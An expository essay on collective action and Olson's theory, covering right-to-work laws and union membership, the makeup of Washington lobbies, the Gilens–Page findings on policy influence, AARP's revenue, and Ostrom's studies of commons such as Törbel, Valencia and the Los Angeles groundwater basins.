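In *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018) tested the political effects of right-to-work laws by comparing neighboring counties across state borders where only one state had such a law, using data from 1980 to 2016. These counties often have similar economies, so differences that appear after a law passes are less likely to come from local conditions. After a law passed, turnout in the counties it covered fell by 2 percentage points and the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 points. The Nation's *How the Right’s War on Unions Is Killing the Democratic Party* publicized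 the vote-share result before the paper came out.

Feigenbaum and colleagues also found some of the expected links between dues and votes. After right-to-work laws passed, unions gave less money to Democrats, and potential Democratic voters were less likely to hear from anyone urging them to vote. Later, fewer working-class candidates served in state legislatures and in Congress. The border comparison is less convincing about state politics as a whole, because counties on either side of a state border also have different governors and legislatures. A state that has just passed a right-to-work law may also have changed its election rules or its public-sector labor law.

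### After *Janus* and Michigan's repeal

In 2018 the Supreme Court extended the right-to-work rule to public employees in every state, holding in *Janus v. AFSCME* that charging fees to those who do not join a union violates the First Amendment. Unions of teachers, police officers and clerks in states like New York and California had been able to charge everyone they represented, but after the ruling they depended on voluntary payment.

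Public-sector unions have not collapsed. Public-sector membership peaked near 39 percent in the mid-1990s and was 32.9 percent in 2025, according to CEPR, so some of the decline may have come before the ruling. About 7.3 million public employees still belonged to unions in 2025. According to the state tables, about 1.8 million workers nationwide, public and private, were covered by a union contract but were not members. Even if all of them worked for a government, four out of five public employees with a union contract would be members.

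Habit may account for some of this. The ruling ended fees for non-members at once, but existing members had to resign if they wanted to stop paying, and many may never have got round to it. New employees have to decide whether to sign up, so membership could erode as they replace older ones. Membership did not collapse suddenly in the first seven years, but that may be too short a period to rule out a slow collapse.

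Michigan's right-to-work law took effect in 2013 and was later repealed. Between August 2012 and August 2014, employment in the state grew by 6 percent while union membership fell by 7 percent, and the number of workers covered by a union contract who were not members more than doubled, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a research group sympathetic to unions. This is a fairly direct sign of free riding, though two months of survey data from one state are not enough for a precise estimate.

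In 2023 Michigan became the first state in 58 years to repeal its right-to-work law. The repeal took effect early in 2024 and has not yet produced a visible recovery in union membership. Union members made up 13.4 percent of Michigan's employees in 2024 and 13.0 percent in 2025, a change too small to mean much in a survey of this size. Non-members made up 9.1 percent of workers covered by union contracts in 2024 and 8.7 percent in 2025. A quick rebound was unlikely because unions still have to negotiate compulsory fees with employers contract by contract, and *Janus* keeps public employees exempt.

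### Why people pay when they need not

Some union members are paying for a service. Richard Murphy's *Why Unions Survive* (2020) examines teachers in the United Kingdom, where unions offer legal help to members accused of misconduct. News stories about allegations against teachers make that protection seem more valuable but don't obviously affect what the union can win for teachers in general. For every five such stories in a region, teachers there were 2.2 percentage points more likely to be union members the next year. The effect was larger when the accused teacher resembled them. Murphy calculated that demand for this protection could explain 45 percent of the growth in teacher union membership from 1992 to 2010.

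This is good evidence for selective incentives, because it identifies the private benefit separately from the decision to join. American unions have less room to use such incentives. They must handle a non-member's complaint under the contract as they would a member's, but they can reserve contract votes and extra insurance for people who pay.

Other members may join because their colleagues expect it. In 1985 the economist Alison Booth used this idea to explain why unions survive without compulsion, building on George Akerlof's theory of social customs. In her account, people who join gain a reputation among their fellow workers, and those who stay out lose it. A simplified version shows how this works. A worker joins if

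v + r·m > d

where d is the dues, v is what he would pay for the union's services, m is the share of his colleagues who belong, and r is what he would pay to keep the good opinion of a workforce in which everybody belonged. Let d be $1,000, v be $300 and r be $1,000. If 90 percent of his colleagues belong, joining is worth $1,200 to him, so he joins. If half belong, it is worth $800 and he doesn't. When workers are alike, membership above 70 percent will grow until everyone belongs, and membership below 70 percent will shrink until nobody does.

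Two workplaces with the same law, dues and wages can end up with very different membership if joining is the custom in only one of them. A compulsory fee may help that custom take hold, and the custom may last for years after the fee has gone. This would fit the differences between Nevada and Utah and the survival of public-sector unions after *Janus*, but the membership tables cannot confirm it because they don't record what workers think of one another.

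Conviction is even harder to observe. A worker may pay because he thinks it unfair to take the raise without sharing the cost, or because he cares about his colleagues' pay. In the unit of 500, his $1,000 adds about $9,200 to the group's total pay. If he values an extra dollar for a colleague as much as about eleven cents for himself, or more, paying is worth it to him even if the union gives him nothing extra and nobody knows whether he paid.

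Olson could fairly reply that insurance and the respect of colleagues are selective incentives, and that a union made up of small local branches is a federated group, the exception he allowed for large organizations. Voluntary membership would then be compatible with his general theory. But he also claimed that most unions need compulsion, and 3.7 million members in right-to-work states are a serious problem for that claim. One could answer that national unions subsidize their branches in those states with compulsory fees collected elsewhere. That defence is weaker for public employees, whose unions have not been able to charge non-members in any state since 2018.

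Some compulsion remains, because the law still gives a majority union the sole right to bargain for everyone, but workers do not have to pay for it. Optional payment seems to leave unions with less money and somewhat fewer workers under contract, as one would expect if workers under-provide a collective good. But most of the workers who still have a contract pay anyway.

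## Whose interests are organized in Washington

Unions made up only 1 percent of the organizations active in Washington politics in 2001. Olson's argument predicts that the rest will include many companies with large stakes but few groups representing interests that millions of people share, except those that have something to sell or can compel people to pay.

In *The Unheavenly Chorus*, Schlozman, Verba and Brady (2012) counted the organizations in the 1981, 1991, 2001 and 2006 editions of a commercial directory that lists every organization with an office in Washington or a hired representative there. They sorted the organizations into 96 categories because broader labels would have hidden differences that matter here. "Citizen group", for example, covers both groups that want cleaner air for everybody and groups that want a benefit for their own constituency.

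| Type of organization | Share in 1981 | Share in 2006 | Organizations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 45.9% | 36.1% | 1,898 |
| Trade and other business associations | 15.5% | 10.7% | 429 |
| Occupational associations | 8.1% | 5.2% | 172 |
| Unions | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Education and health | 2.5% | 9.8% | 1,190 |
| State and local governments | 5.1% | 11.8% | 1,292 |
| Public-interest groups | 3.8% | 4.1% | 313 |
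| Racial, religious, age, gender and similar groups | 2.7% | 3.8% | 347 |
| Social welfare and the poor | 0.5% | 0.9% | 95 |
| Foreign, other and unknown | 14.2% | 16.8% | 1,360 |
| All organizations | 6,681 | 13,777 | 7,096 |

Business, including foreign firms, associations of executives and business think tanks, fell from 69 percent of the total to 51.5 percent. This is partly because the directory's editors stopped searching the files of regulatory agencies after 1981 for companies that had hired Washington lawyers. The number of radio and television stations listed then fell from more than 800 to fewer than 150. Hospitals, universities and local governments gained most of the share that business lost, while groups representing broad sections of the public or the poor gained very little.

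Schlozman, in *Louder Chorus — Same Accent*, extended the count to 2011 and found that business was still a majority. Organizations for the less privileged did not exceed 3 percent in any year. Total lobbying spending, adjusted for inflation, rose from $2.07 billion in 2000–2001 to $3.33 billion ten years later. Business organizations account for about 72 percent of lobbying spending, according to a review of the 2012 book in the magazine America.

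All this looks much as Olson would have expected. In 2001 there were about 1,500 trade and other business associations in Washington and about 30 consumer groups. Some interests had no lobbyists. After the banking crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve kept interest rates low, which helped the banks and cost savers money. The journalist Gretchen Morgenson noted that savers had no lobbyists, while the banks had many.

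Unequal resources are another possible explanation. In 1960 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whose image of a heavenly chorus gave the book its title, pointed out that organizing takes money, skill and connections, which poor people lack. Olson's theory would not distinguish between veterans and public housing tenants if the two groups were equally numerous and cared equally about their benefits, but the veterans would still find it easier to organize.

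The counts support Schattschneider too. Among more than 11,000 organizations in the 2001 directory, Schlozman and colleagues found none in which people receiving means-tested benefits spoke for themselves. Less than 1 percent worked on behalf of the poor, and nearly two-thirds of those were service providers such as food banks, whose tax status limits how much they may lobby. Public-interest groups, such as those seeking cleaner air or lower taxes, made up under 5 percent of the total. Poverty cannot explain their small number, because plenty of people who want these things can afford dues, so free riding is the more likely cause.

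The number of organizations is also a crude measure of strength, because the database counts the National Frozen Pizza Institute and a union with a million members as one entry each.

### Lobbies without members

Olson wrote mostly about associations that have to persuade people to join. Few Washington lobbies are like that. In 2001, only 12 percent of them had individuals as members. Another 17 percent were associations of institutions, like the American Bankers Association, 12 percent were governments, and 53 percent were single institutions such as companies, universities and hospitals. By 2011, according to *Organizations and the Democratic Representation of Interests* (2015), membership associations of any kind were barely a quarter of the total, and a majority of the organizations had no members in the ordinary sense. Nearly two-thirds of those without members were corporations.

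Companies are common among the interests organized in Washington because they can lobby without first forming a group. A company that wants a defence contract does not have a collective action problem, because the contract is a private good and the company will get all of it. It already has revenue, staff and somebody with the authority to hire a lobbyist. Its shareholders and customers pay for the lobbying without being asked to contribute. A consumer group has to raise money, hire staff and decide who can act for it before it can lobby Congress.

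Most of the organizations that entered Washington politics after 1981 already existed for some other purpose before they took up lobbying. Native American tribes are an example. In 2001, nearly half of the racial, ethnic and religious organizations in the directory represented Native Americans, and they outnumbered organizations for African Americans by six to one. Most of the Native American organizations were tribal governments. A 1988 federal law on tribal gambling had given tribes a larger stake in federal policy and, through their casinos, the money to lobby. Of the tribes represented in Washington, 83 percent were involved in casino gambling.

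Even among the large American firms in the Standard and Poor's 500 index, about a third were missing from the directory in 2006. Some may have been free riding on their trade associations, and others may have had little to gain.

Because so many lobbies are institutions, it is hard to say whom they represent. Schlozman and colleagues tried assigning each economic organization to the people whose interests it most plausibly served. Executives and managers were 10 percent of American adults but had 74 percent of the organizations. Professionals, another 10 percent of adults, had 17 percent, and the remaining 80 percent had 9 percent. This calculation assumes that a corporation represents only its managers, which is too strong, since a car maker lobbying for a tariff may also be protecting its workers' jobs. Assuming that corporations also represent their workers to some extent would narrow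 the gap, but it would mean that those workers depend on their employer to represent them.

### Whether policy follows the organized

Inequality among lobbies matters more if lobbying affects policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure that effect. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 questions from national opinion polls between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy, then checked whether the government adopted each change within four years.

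For each question they estimated the share in favour among people with the median income and among people at the ninetieth percentile, whose households had about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. The first group stood for average citizens and the second for the economic elite. For interest groups they used lists of powerful lobbies from *Fortune* magazine and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They scored the groups' position on each question as

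ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

where F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same for groups opposed. The logarithms make each additional group count for less. The first strong opponent lowers the score by 0.69, and the sixth lowers it by only 0.15.

The preferences of average citizens, affluent people and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page tested them separately. When they put all three into the same regression, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for the affluent and for interest groups changed little, from 0.81 to 0.76 and from 0.59 to 0.56 respectively. A change favoured by a fifth of affluent people had an 18 percent chance of adoption, compared with 45 percent for one favoured by four-fifths. The chance was 16 percent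 when five interest groups were strongly opposed and none were in favour, and 47 percent when groups were strongly in favour.

Business groups had nearly twice the combined effect of mass-membership groups, although an individual business group was no more influential than an individual mass-membership group. Business did better mainly because about twice as many of its groups took part in a typical dispute, as Olson's theory would suggest.

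The finding about affluent individuals, by contrast, concerns a latent group by Olson's definition, since the richest tenth of American households numbers more than ten million. Its preferences had almost no correlation with the positions of interest groups (0.05), so these lobbies evidently did not convey its views to Congress. Campaign donations might have done so, or politicians might have shared those views because most of them are affluent themselves, but Olson's theory explains neither possibility.

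Critics have mostly attacked the claim about average citizens, whose preferences had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the affluent. This makes it difficult to separate the two groups' influence. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir reported that the regression tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle by a wide margin. Peter Enns argued in the same year that middle-income people can be well represented even if nobody listens to them. Suppose 70 percent of the affluent and 60 percent of average citizens favour one policy, while 40 and 30 percent favour another. A government that follows only the affluent will pass the first and reject the second, which is also what average citizens want.

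Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), counted how often affluent and middle-income Americans disagreed. Majorities of both groups took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the groups were about 11 percentage points apart on average, and the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the middle.

Gilens replied to Enns that winning by coincidence is not influence, since people who win only when the rich agree with them will lose when the rich change their minds. He and Page had also pointed out in their original article that the disagreements covered serious matters, including taxes, trade and corporate regulation.

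The 53 percent is close to what Gilens and Page's estimates imply, so it does not refute them. When two groups are 11 points apart and on opposite sides of a question, support in both is usually near 50 percent. A straight line between the two adoption rates for the affluent gives a 34 percent chance of adoption when about 55 percent of them are in favour and 29 percent when about 45 percent are. The affluent therefore win 34 percent of the time when they want a change and 71 percent of the time when they oppose one. If the disagreements are split evenly between the two cases, they win about 52 percent of the time. The middle wins nearly as often because most proposals fail, and it often opposed the ones that did.

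The two sides measure different things. Matsusaka (2026), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, distinguishes *congruence*, whether a legislator's vote matches what constituents want, from *responsiveness*, how closely votes rise and fall with opinion. He argues that in theory neither implies the other. A count of wins measures congruence, while the regression estimates responsiveness. Average citizens may therefore get much of what they want even if they have little power to change policy.

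The inequality does not seem to be unique to the United States. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that German policy also followed the opinions of better-off groups more closely, although private money matters much less in German campaigns. If so, American campaign finance cannot fully explain the inequality.

### Issues that never come up

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about lobbying. They followed 98 issues on which interest groups were active in Washington and compared each side's resources, such as lobbying budgets, campaign donations and membership. Schlozman and colleagues describe the relationship between resources and success in that study as very weak, while Gilens and Page see in the same results a modest tendency for the richer side to win.

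The two studies' findings differ less than they seem to. In both, groups shifted the odds, but outcomes depended mostly on other things. In Gilens and Page's regression, all the preferences together accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

Baumgartner and his co-authors did not conclude that money is useless. Rich lobbies often have poor allies and rich opponents. When Congress considered a ban on most online gambling in 2006, Visa, the major sports leagues and several conservative Christian groups supported it, while gambling companies, technology firms and an association of poker players opposed it. Comparing the two sides' budgets would not have helped much in predicting the outcome. Existing law also reflects old victories. Sugar producers, for example, keep their high prices as long as the current program stays in place.

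The choice of issues may matter even more. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 changes in the law are possible. Half would help a few companies at the public's expense, and half would do the reverse. Companies get Congress to consider 200 of theirs, while public-interest groups get it to consider 20. Three in ten of the proposals considered become law, whoever backs them. A researcher who studied those 220 proposals would correctly find that resources did not affect the chance of success, even though the companies would have won 60 new laws and the public 6.

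There is some evidence for this kind of bias. In a study of lobbying reports from 1996, Baumgartner and Beth Leech found that many issues attracted only one or two interests, and that business had its greatest advantage on those issues. Gilens and Page probably missed many such cases, because pollsters rarely ask about a tax break for a single company. But nobody has a list of the issues that never came up, so nobody can say how large the bias is. An absent group may have been unable to organize, or it may not have cared.

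### AARP

AARP, formerly the American Association of Retired Persons, is the most striking exception to Olson's prediction. It lobbies on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, and on Social Security, the public pension. Anyone aged 50 or over can join, and with nearly 38 million members it is clearly what Olson called a latent group.

People get something for joining AARP, which lends its name to insurance and other products and collects royalties from the companies that sell them. AARP's *2018 Audited Financial Statement* shows $939 million in royalties and $300 million in membership dues. For 2024, Paddock Post's *Executive Compensation at AARP (2024)* (2026) gives about $900 million in royalties and $371 million in dues, out of about $2 billion in ordinary revenue. Advertising in its publications brought in another $162 million.

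Axios' *UnitedHealth paid AARP $9B to sell Medicare products* (2025) reports that AARP also received an exceptional payment of $9 billion in 2024 from UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer, under an agreement for the insurer to continue selling AARP-branded Medicare products. The agreement runs for 12 years, according to Paddock Post, so the payment equals $750 million a year, about twice what members paid in dues.

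These accounts fit the by-product theory very well. Members supply less than a fifth of AARP's ordinary revenue, and each pays a small fee that also gives access to the discounts and the insurance. Paddock (2026), in *How Revenue is Spent at AARP (2024)*, puts the fee at $15 to $20 a year. Olson thought such an organization needs protection from competition, and AARP gets it from its name and its access to 38 million people, neither of which a rival could easily copy.

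AARP's members have not always agreed with its lobbying. In 1988 it supported a law that expanded Medicare and charged better-off retirees for it. Many older people were furious, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year. AARP survived, as one would expect if most members belonged for the services. Critics also see a conflict of interest, because AARP lobbies on Medicare while earning so much from a company that sells Medicare insurance. Yet Gilens and Page found that AARP, like the unions, tends to favour the same policies as the average citizen, so a lobby that depends on royalties can still represent people fairly well.

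The accounts cannot show why each member joined. At $15 a year, some people may want somebody to defend Social Security enough to pay even without the discounts. Testing this would require taking the services away and seeing who stayed.

AARP's income also does not explain all of the political strength of older Americans. They vote at high rates, and because Medicare and Social Security are not means-tested, many of the people who depend on them have money and education. Schlozman and colleagues add that old age is permanent, whereas unemployed people hope to find work soon and so have little reason to build an organization for the unemployed. Politicians would have reason to fear retired voters even without AARP, though the by-product theory can explain how AARP pays its staff.

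## Pastures, irrigation canals and groundwater basins run by their users

AARP pays for its lobbying by selling services that it can withhold from people who do not join. Herders, farmers and fishers who share a natural resource usually have no such services to sell, yet some groups of them have limited their own use of the resource for centuries. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, compared such groups with others that failed. Many policy analysts at the time believed that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a government takes control or somebody divides it into private property. They relied partly on Olson and partly on the biologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons".

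A *common-pool resource* is a natural or man-made resource that is costly, but not impossible, to fence off, and that people use up as they take from it. Fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation canals are examples. A clean canal is a collective good for everyone along it, so each user is tempted to leave the maintenance to others, as in a lobby. Users of a common-pool resource must also limit how much each of them takes, because a new herd on a pasture, for example, leaves less grass for the others. A lobby does not have this problem, since a tariff protects the old firms just as well when it also protects a new one.

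Suppose 100 herders share a pasture equally. One more cow would give its owner 100 francs' worth of milk but destroy 300 francs' worth of grazing, and his share of that loss would be only 3 francs. In the participation condition, taking part here means leaving the cow at home. This costs him 100 francs and saves him 3 francs' worth of grazing, so he will do it only if the selective incentive, *s*, is worth more than 97 francs. If guards catch half of all offenders, the fine must exceed 194 francs.

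The same feature also helps the users somewhat. A farmer who takes water out of turn leaves a neighbour short, which gives the neighbour a reason to complain, whereas a free rider in a lobby hurts nobody in particular.

### Cows in Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. The villagers own their fields and gardens privately but share the high summer pastures and the forests. In 1483, villagers founded an association to regulate the common land, and a rule of 1517 says that no citizen may send more cows up the mountain than he can feed during the winter. Since winter hay comes mostly from private meadows, the rule ties each family's use of the common pastures to the land it owns. The rule also keeps outsiders off the pastures, because buying land in Törbel does not make the buyer a citizen.

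A local official enforces the rule and keeps half of every fine. His job is easy because herdsmen look after all the cows together in summer, and the animals have to be counted on arrival anyway, since each family's share of the cheese depends on how many it sent. The cattle owners meet every year to elect officials and settle policy, and each owes labour or fees in proportion to his cattle.

Ostrom took the Törbel case from the anthropologist Robert Netting and gives no count of how often people broke the rules, so the evidence that they obey is indirect. The pasture has stayed productive for centuries, and reports of overgrazing are rare across the Swiss Alps. Haller and his co-authors likewise describe Swiss local organizations that have managed alpine pastures and forests for several centuries. The rules may not be the only reason Törbel's pasture has stayed productive, because late marriage,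 celibacy and emigration also held down the number of people who needed the land.

### The water court of Valencia

Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia irrigate 16,000 hectares from the river Turia. More than four-fifths of the farms are smaller than one hectare, so there must be thousands of irrigators. They belong to separate communities, one for each canal. In 1435, 84 irrigators on two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules, many of which were already old.

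When water is short, each canal serves its farms in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer may take as much as he needs, provided he wastes none. If he misses it, he must wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops that need water most come first. The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, called a syndic, who must farm there himself and who employs guards to patrol the canal. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral. They question the parties without lawyers and rule at once, and the syndic of the canal in dispute stands aside.

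The best figures on breaches come from Castellón, which had a similar system and whose books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. There were 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the charges and farmers the rest. Around 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally, and most of the others were for damage such as flooding a road. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year were fined only once that year. The fines were a few pennies at most.

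Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water. The 200 recorded thefts therefore came from 25,000 opportunities, a rate of 0.8 percent. She recognized that the guards must have missed some thefts, but thought the record remarkable even if the true number was four times as high. The record looks less remarkable per household, at one theft a year for every five households. The system kept theft low enough that water still reached the end of the canal, so it evidently did not depend on everybody obeying.

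### The pumping race under Los Angeles

The origins of the Swiss and Spanish rules are lost, so these cases can't show how a group without rules acquires them. Ostrom had watched one group do so in Los Angeles. The city sits on several groundwater basins, which supply cheap water and store it for times of high demand. By the 1940s pumpers were taking out more water than rain replaced, and seawater was entering the wells along the coast.

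The law gave users another reason to overpump. A landowner had a right to the water under his land, but a city or water company could acquire a superior right if, for five years, it openly pumped more than the basin could spare. Anyone who held back therefore risked losing his claim, so lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend themselves later.

In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much water as the other 30 producers combined. It had almost enough at stake to act alone, like the largest member of what Olson called a privileged group, and from 1914 to 1923 it replenished the basin at its own expense for everybody's benefit. By the 1930s it was no longer willing to do this and asked the others to reduce their pumping along with it. It failed to persuade them and sued them in 1937.

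Without the lawsuit, the pumping race would have continued until the users agreed to stop it. Once the suit was filed, a judge would decide if they could not agree, and nobody knew whose rights he would put first. In a simplified version of Ostrom's figures, landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet a year and the cities and companies pump 18,000, but the basin can supply only 22,000. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land one foot deep.) If the judge favoured the cities and companies, the landowners would be left with 4,000. If he favoured the landowners, the others would be left with 10,000. An equal percentage cut gives the landowners 8,800 and the others 13,200, so both sides avoid their worst outcome and a long trial. After a court-appointed expert had measured the basin, lawyers drafted an agreement on these lines in only six months, and all but one party eventually signed.

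Organizing the users was harder in the West Basin because about 500 parties had claims and those inland were in less danger from the sea. The producers formed an association that met regularly and circulated the technical facts. In the early 1950s its lawyers and engineers drafted an agreement to cut pumping by roughly a quarter to a third, which would take effect only once the owners of 80 percent of the water rights had signed. The signers' share reached 82.5 percent in 1954.

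Olson had objected that members can leave it to others to sign such a pledge, and the city of Hawthorne did. It refused to sign, pumped more than before, and saved at least $100,000. But the others signed anyway, and in 1961 a court imposed the limits on Hawthorne too.

A *watermaster*, an official appointed by the court and funded mostly by the pumpers, checks the meters and publishes how much each party has pumped. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its limit in the early years, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the violation, and the company soon complied. Ostrom found that breaches by the original parties had been insignificant over a combined 107 years of operation in three basins. Newcomers who pumped without buying rights faced lawsuits.

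The West Basin is weaker evidence about large groups than its 500 parties suggest. Nineteen producers pumped about 85 percent of the water. In Olson's terms they were an intermediate group, small enough to notice one another, surrounded by several hundred small users whose decisions hardly mattered. They also had a court that could bind those who refused, although they designed the limits themselves. The litigation took 18 years and cost about $3 million. Producers in the neighbouring Central Basin, which had around 750 well owners, learned from it and settled within four years at a cost of $450,000.

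### A fishery with too many nets

Small numbers do not guarantee success. About 300 fishers lived in the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, and many of them fished from the beach with half-mile nets. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the fishers took turns under an elaborate rule that gave every net a fair chance at the best place and hour. Three men were murdered in the village during the two years the anthropologist Paul Alexander spent there, but he never saw a dispute about whose turn it was to fish.

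The rule divided the fishing among the nets but did not limit their number. Each net had eight shares. With 20 nets, a man who owned one share received 1/160 of the catch. If his two sons divided the share, each would get 1/320, but if one kept it and the other joined in making a new net, each would get 1/168. This nearly doubled the family's income, and nearly all the gain came from other families, because the extra net caught no extra fish.

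A 1933 law capped the number of nets, and the village registered 32. Higher fish prices later made new nets more attractive, and some fishers persuaded officials not to enforce the cap. By 1971 there were about 100 nets, although 20 or 30 would have been enough. Each net cost three times an average household's yearly income, and the average net was used seven times that year.

### What the successful groups had in common

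Ostrom drew eight *design principles* from cases like these. She thought these features helped to explain why some arrangements last. Each principle can be read as changing one term of the participation condition, though she did not use that condition herself.

| Principle | Effect on the participation condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Raises the value of restraint, because outsiders cannot take what members save |
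| 2. Rules that fit local conditions and match burdens to benefits | Keeps each member's cost in line with his gain |
| 3. Users can help to change the rules | Lowers the cost of obeying, because users can drop rules that do not work |
| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | Makes rewards and penalties depend on what people really do |
| 5. Penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious offences | Raises the cost of persistent cheating without driving away people who slip once |
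| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Lowers the cost of enforcement and corrects unfair penalties |
| 7. Governments let the users organize | Keeps outsiders from cancelling the users' penalties |
| 8. In larger systems, small units nested within bigger ones | Keeps penalties and reputation working in groups whose members know one another |

The small fines are puzzling because it would have taken a fine of 194 francs to deter the herder in the example above, and the farmers of Castellón were fined only pennies for taking water that might save a crop. Offenders also lost their reputation, which is part of the explanation. Ostrom found the rest in the political scientist Margaret Levi's work on taxes. Levi argued that most taxpayers are willing to pay so long as they believe that others are paying too and that the government keeps its side of the bargain. They need the tax office mainly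 as proof that cheats get caught. On this view, a small fine reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone who hears of it that they are not foolish to obey.

This assumes that people prefer to obey when most others do. A purely selfish farmer who was sure that his neighbours would obey would still steal water if the fine was small enough. Ostrom's cases suggest that few farmers were like that, but they don't show whether farmers obeyed because they valued fairness or because they feared their neighbours. Experiments in which people can pay to punish one another are better suited to distinguishing these motives.

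Monitoring also looks like a collective good, because it takes the guard's time and everyone benefits when a thief is caught. The successful groups often rewarded the person who did it. The official in Törbel kept half the fines, and at Castellón a third went to the accuser. In Valencia the next farmer in line waits beside the canal for his own water, so he watches the man ahead of him with no extra effort.

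### Later tests of the principles

Ostrom compared groups that lasted with groups that failed. The lasting groups met every principle that applied to them, and no failed group met more than three. She had derived the principles from the lasting groups, so the comparison does not test them independently. She also chose cases that had clear information rather than sampling at random, and she called the list of principles speculative.

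Other researchers soon applied Ostrom's design principles elsewhere. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that had evaluated the principles and found them well supported. Their 2009 working paper, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, had covered 112 studies. The blog post *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* explains that the published review split the first, second and fourth principles in two. The review separated clear boundaries around the users, for instance, from clear boundaries around the resource. This distinction mattered at Mawelle, where everyone knew where the beach was but there was no effective limit on who could bring a net to it.

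*Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (2016), by Jacopo Baggio and his co-authors, examined combinations of management principles in 69 irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. In all three, it mattered that rules suited local conditions and that what people took out fairly matched what they put in. Defining who could use the resource mattered more where the resource moves, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more where it stays in place.

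These reviews show that the principles and success tend to occur together, but they are less informative about cause, because nobody assigned the rules at random. A village whose people already trust one another may find it easier both to hire guards and to spare the forest, and the users of a ruined fishery cannot afford guards. The Los Angeles basins offer some evidence that rules can change behavior, because the same pumpers in the same places raced to extract water before the agreements and stopped racing afterwards.

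### Incentives that the users supply

These cases are consistent with Olson's claim that independent, voluntary contributions fall short, because Ostrom's successful users bound themselves to rules instead of acting independently. Many of those rules resemble the one arrangement that Olson said would avoid a shortfall, in which members divide costs in the same proportion as benefits. The herders of Törbel owe labour according to how many cattle they have, and the Spanish irrigators who receive the most water pay the highest fees. Even so, Ostrom strongly doubted that her groups had found the best possible solutions. The final West Basin agreement allowed producers to pump about 64,000 acre-feet a year, more than twice what the court's expert thought the basin could sustain, and they had to create a public district to tax pumping and buy water to refill the basin.

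These cases are also consistent with Olson's boldest claim, that a large group provides nothing without coercion or selective incentives. Fines, shares of the cheese, the loss of an irrigation turn and bad publicity are all selective incentives. Many of the groups were not latent either, since a farmer readily notices when someone upstream steals water. Valencia has thousands of irrigators, but it is close to what Olson called a federated group, in which people deal mainly with a small unit.

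The evidence does undermine the conclusion others drew from Olson, that a government or an owner must supply the incentives from outside. Olson left a gap here. A system of guards and fines benefits everyone, so by his reasoning nobody should pay to set one up. The users Ostrom studied did set up such systems, but only the Los Angeles cases show how. There, a few large pumpers had enough at stake to pay for lawyers.

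### How far the lessons extend

Ostrom deliberately studied small systems, each within one country and with between 50 and 15,000 users, most of whom depended heavily on the resource for their living. She conceded that the pessimistic models predict well for large resources whose users do not communicate and ignore the effects of their actions. Her cases therefore leave Olson's claim about group size largely untested. Size seems not to have been decisive within her range, since a group of 300 fishers failed and a group of 500 groundwater pumpers succeeded.

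Two studies of forest groups, all tiny by the standards of national politics, found that the smallest groups are not always the best at protecting forests. Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal's *Group Size and Collective Action* (2001) found that among village forest councils in the Indian Himalaya, medium-sized groups were the most likely to hire a guard. A guard costs about the same whatever the size of the village, so a small village struggles to pay him, while a very large group struggles to collect the money. Wu Yang and his co-authors reported in 2013 that among groups of households monitoring the forest in China's Wolong Nature Reserve, those of intermediate size put in the most effort and had the largest gains in forest cover.

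Ostrom's answer to the problem of scale is to nest small groups inside larger ones. If 50 people form a unit, 50 units send delegates to a council, and so on upwards, four levels are enough for 6.25 million people. But units can free ride on one another just as individuals can, so the upper levels need their own monitoring and penalties. This is easier in irrigation than in most causes, because the next canal runs short of water when the users of one canal take too much, while a local branch's failure to help a national campaign has no such visible effect.

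A larger area also contains more kinds of people, with more to disagree about. In the Mojave region east of Los Angeles, one agency tried to settle rights across about 15 groundwater basins at once, under the same state law that the Los Angeles pumpers had used. Residents disagreed about whether there was a shortage and whether large and small pumpers deserved equal treatment, and they had no voluntary associations in which to discuss these questions. The lawsuit ran from 1966 to 1974, and pumping was still unrestricted when Ostrom wrote.

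Ostrom and four co-authors were cautious about global resources such as the atmosphere in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999). They pointed out that more participants make it harder to agree on rules and enforce them, that treaties bind only the states that accept them, and that people who ruin the planet have no other to move to. Eduardo Araral went further in *Ostrom, Hardin and the Commons* (2014), arguing that Hardin was probably right about national and global commons even if he was wrong about villages. It is hard to see how millions of strangers could know who belongs to the group, notice who is cheating or care about a cheat's reputation.

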